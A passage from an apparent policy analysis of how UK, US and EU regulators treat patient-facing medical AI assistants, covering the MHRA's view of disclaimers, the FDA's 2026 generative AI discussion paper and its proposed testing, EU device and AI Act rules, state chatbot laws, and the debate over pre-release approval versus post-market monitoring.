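The last row of the table suggests that a developer might avoid device regulation by removing the names of possible conditions and keeping the advice on whether to go to A&E. This is odd, because a mistake in that advice could kill someone. The 2023 position suggests that the assistant would still be regulated, since it has clearly been adapted for a medical purpose. The developer would be wise to ask the MHRA before relying on the exemption.

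A disclaimer is unlikely to be enough. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, by the law firm Bristows, reports that the MHRA considers warnings such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate where a design change could reduce the risk. The guidance covers software that writes up consultations, but the same reasoning would apply to an assistant with "Do not diagnose" in its prompt. The developer should test whether the assistant diagnoses people anyway.

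### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026, and comments closed on 19 October. On its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, so the rules above still apply.

The FDA suggests rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain rates high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. A product for patients could rate higher because patients can't easily check the answer. These ratings are somewhat inconsistent with the current list, which classes questionnaires about where to seek care as low risk.

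Testing before release would have two stages. In the first, the developer would run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through benchmarks. These would test, among other things, whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose, admits uncertainty, asks follow-up questions and answers consistently. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily would also count as an error. The grader, even if it was itself a model, would have to be independent of both the product's developer and the model's developer.

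The second stage would use more realistic tests, ranging from past patients' messages and trained actors to a prospective study, depending on the risk. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers these methods reasonable but expects sample sizes to be the hard part. The FDA concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

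The FDA has already cleared one product with a patient-facing language model. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 and calls its product the first of its kind. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed clinical protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. The case therefore shows that a narrow product can be cleared, but it is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat an assistant that answers any health question.

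### EU and state laws

EU law is stricter about software like the medical assistant. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must review software in all three classes.

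The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside review, and systems for triaging emergency patients. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

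Several US states have passed narrower laws. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. A developer could violate the California law if their prompt tells the model to act as a doctor and the assistant then introduces itself as one. None of these three laws requires testing whether the assistant recognises emergencies.

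### Should health chatbots need approval before release?

Supporters of approval can point out that the usual pressures on a bad product hardly work here. Users often can't tell that an answer is wrong, lawsuits reveal only some of the harm, and a developer can avoid the law by changing the label. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, makes this last argument about ChatGPT Health, which is marketed as not for diagnosis, and contends that such a statement is not enough to escape FDA regulation. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that people regularly use chatbots as mental health tools whatever their developers call them.

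Opponents argue that approval is expensive and slow, and that patients suffer for it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, cites an annual registration fee of $11,423 and the cost of performance data, risk management and later reports. The fee is trivial for a large company but could matter to a charity. But Reason's argument is about wellness chatbots that don't claim to treat any illness, and it is less persuasive for an assistant that tells people whether to call an ambulance. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports a risk-based approach but warns that a badly calibrated one could delay access to useful tools.

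Delay would do the most harm to people who can't afford a doctor or live far from one. If the law covered only products sold for medical use, they could still ask a general chatbot about chest pain, so requiring approval might delay the better-tested product while leaving the general one available.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the assistant helps people more than what they use now. Suppose a year's delay affects a million conversations, 5,000 of them about emergencies, and that 60 per cent of people in those emergencies now get care in time. If the assistant would have raised that share to 65 per cent, 250 people miss timely care because of the delay, whereas if it would have lowered the share to 55 per cent, 250 people get timely care because of the delay. The trial of chatbots against usual sources found no reliable difference in the choice of service, but it used models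 from 2024 and its participants could all use a search engine or the NHS website, so neither side can assume that the assistant would be better or worse for people with fewer options.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

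Monitoring is a poor substitute for some tests, though. At the same rate of emergencies, the developer needs 600,000 conversations to observe 3,000 emergencies, and an assistant that misses 1 per cent of them would by then have missed about 30. Written test cases could reveal the same weakness without putting anyone at risk.

Trading a lighter test before release for monitoring afterwards also requires companies to accept the monitoring. When the FDA asked how to track the performance of AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. If the test became lighter and companies took on no new duties after release, patients would have less protection at both stages.

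A staged release seems the best of these options for the medical assistant. The assistant would first have to pass the emergency tests and a user trial. The developer would then offer it to a limited number of people under close supervision, and expand access only if the results held up. Patients would get access sooner than if the developer had to rule out every rare harm in advance. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended something similar in September 2026. The commission compared the first stage to a learner driver's L-plates, and also called for continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. When the recommendations came out, the government had not yet said which it would adopt.
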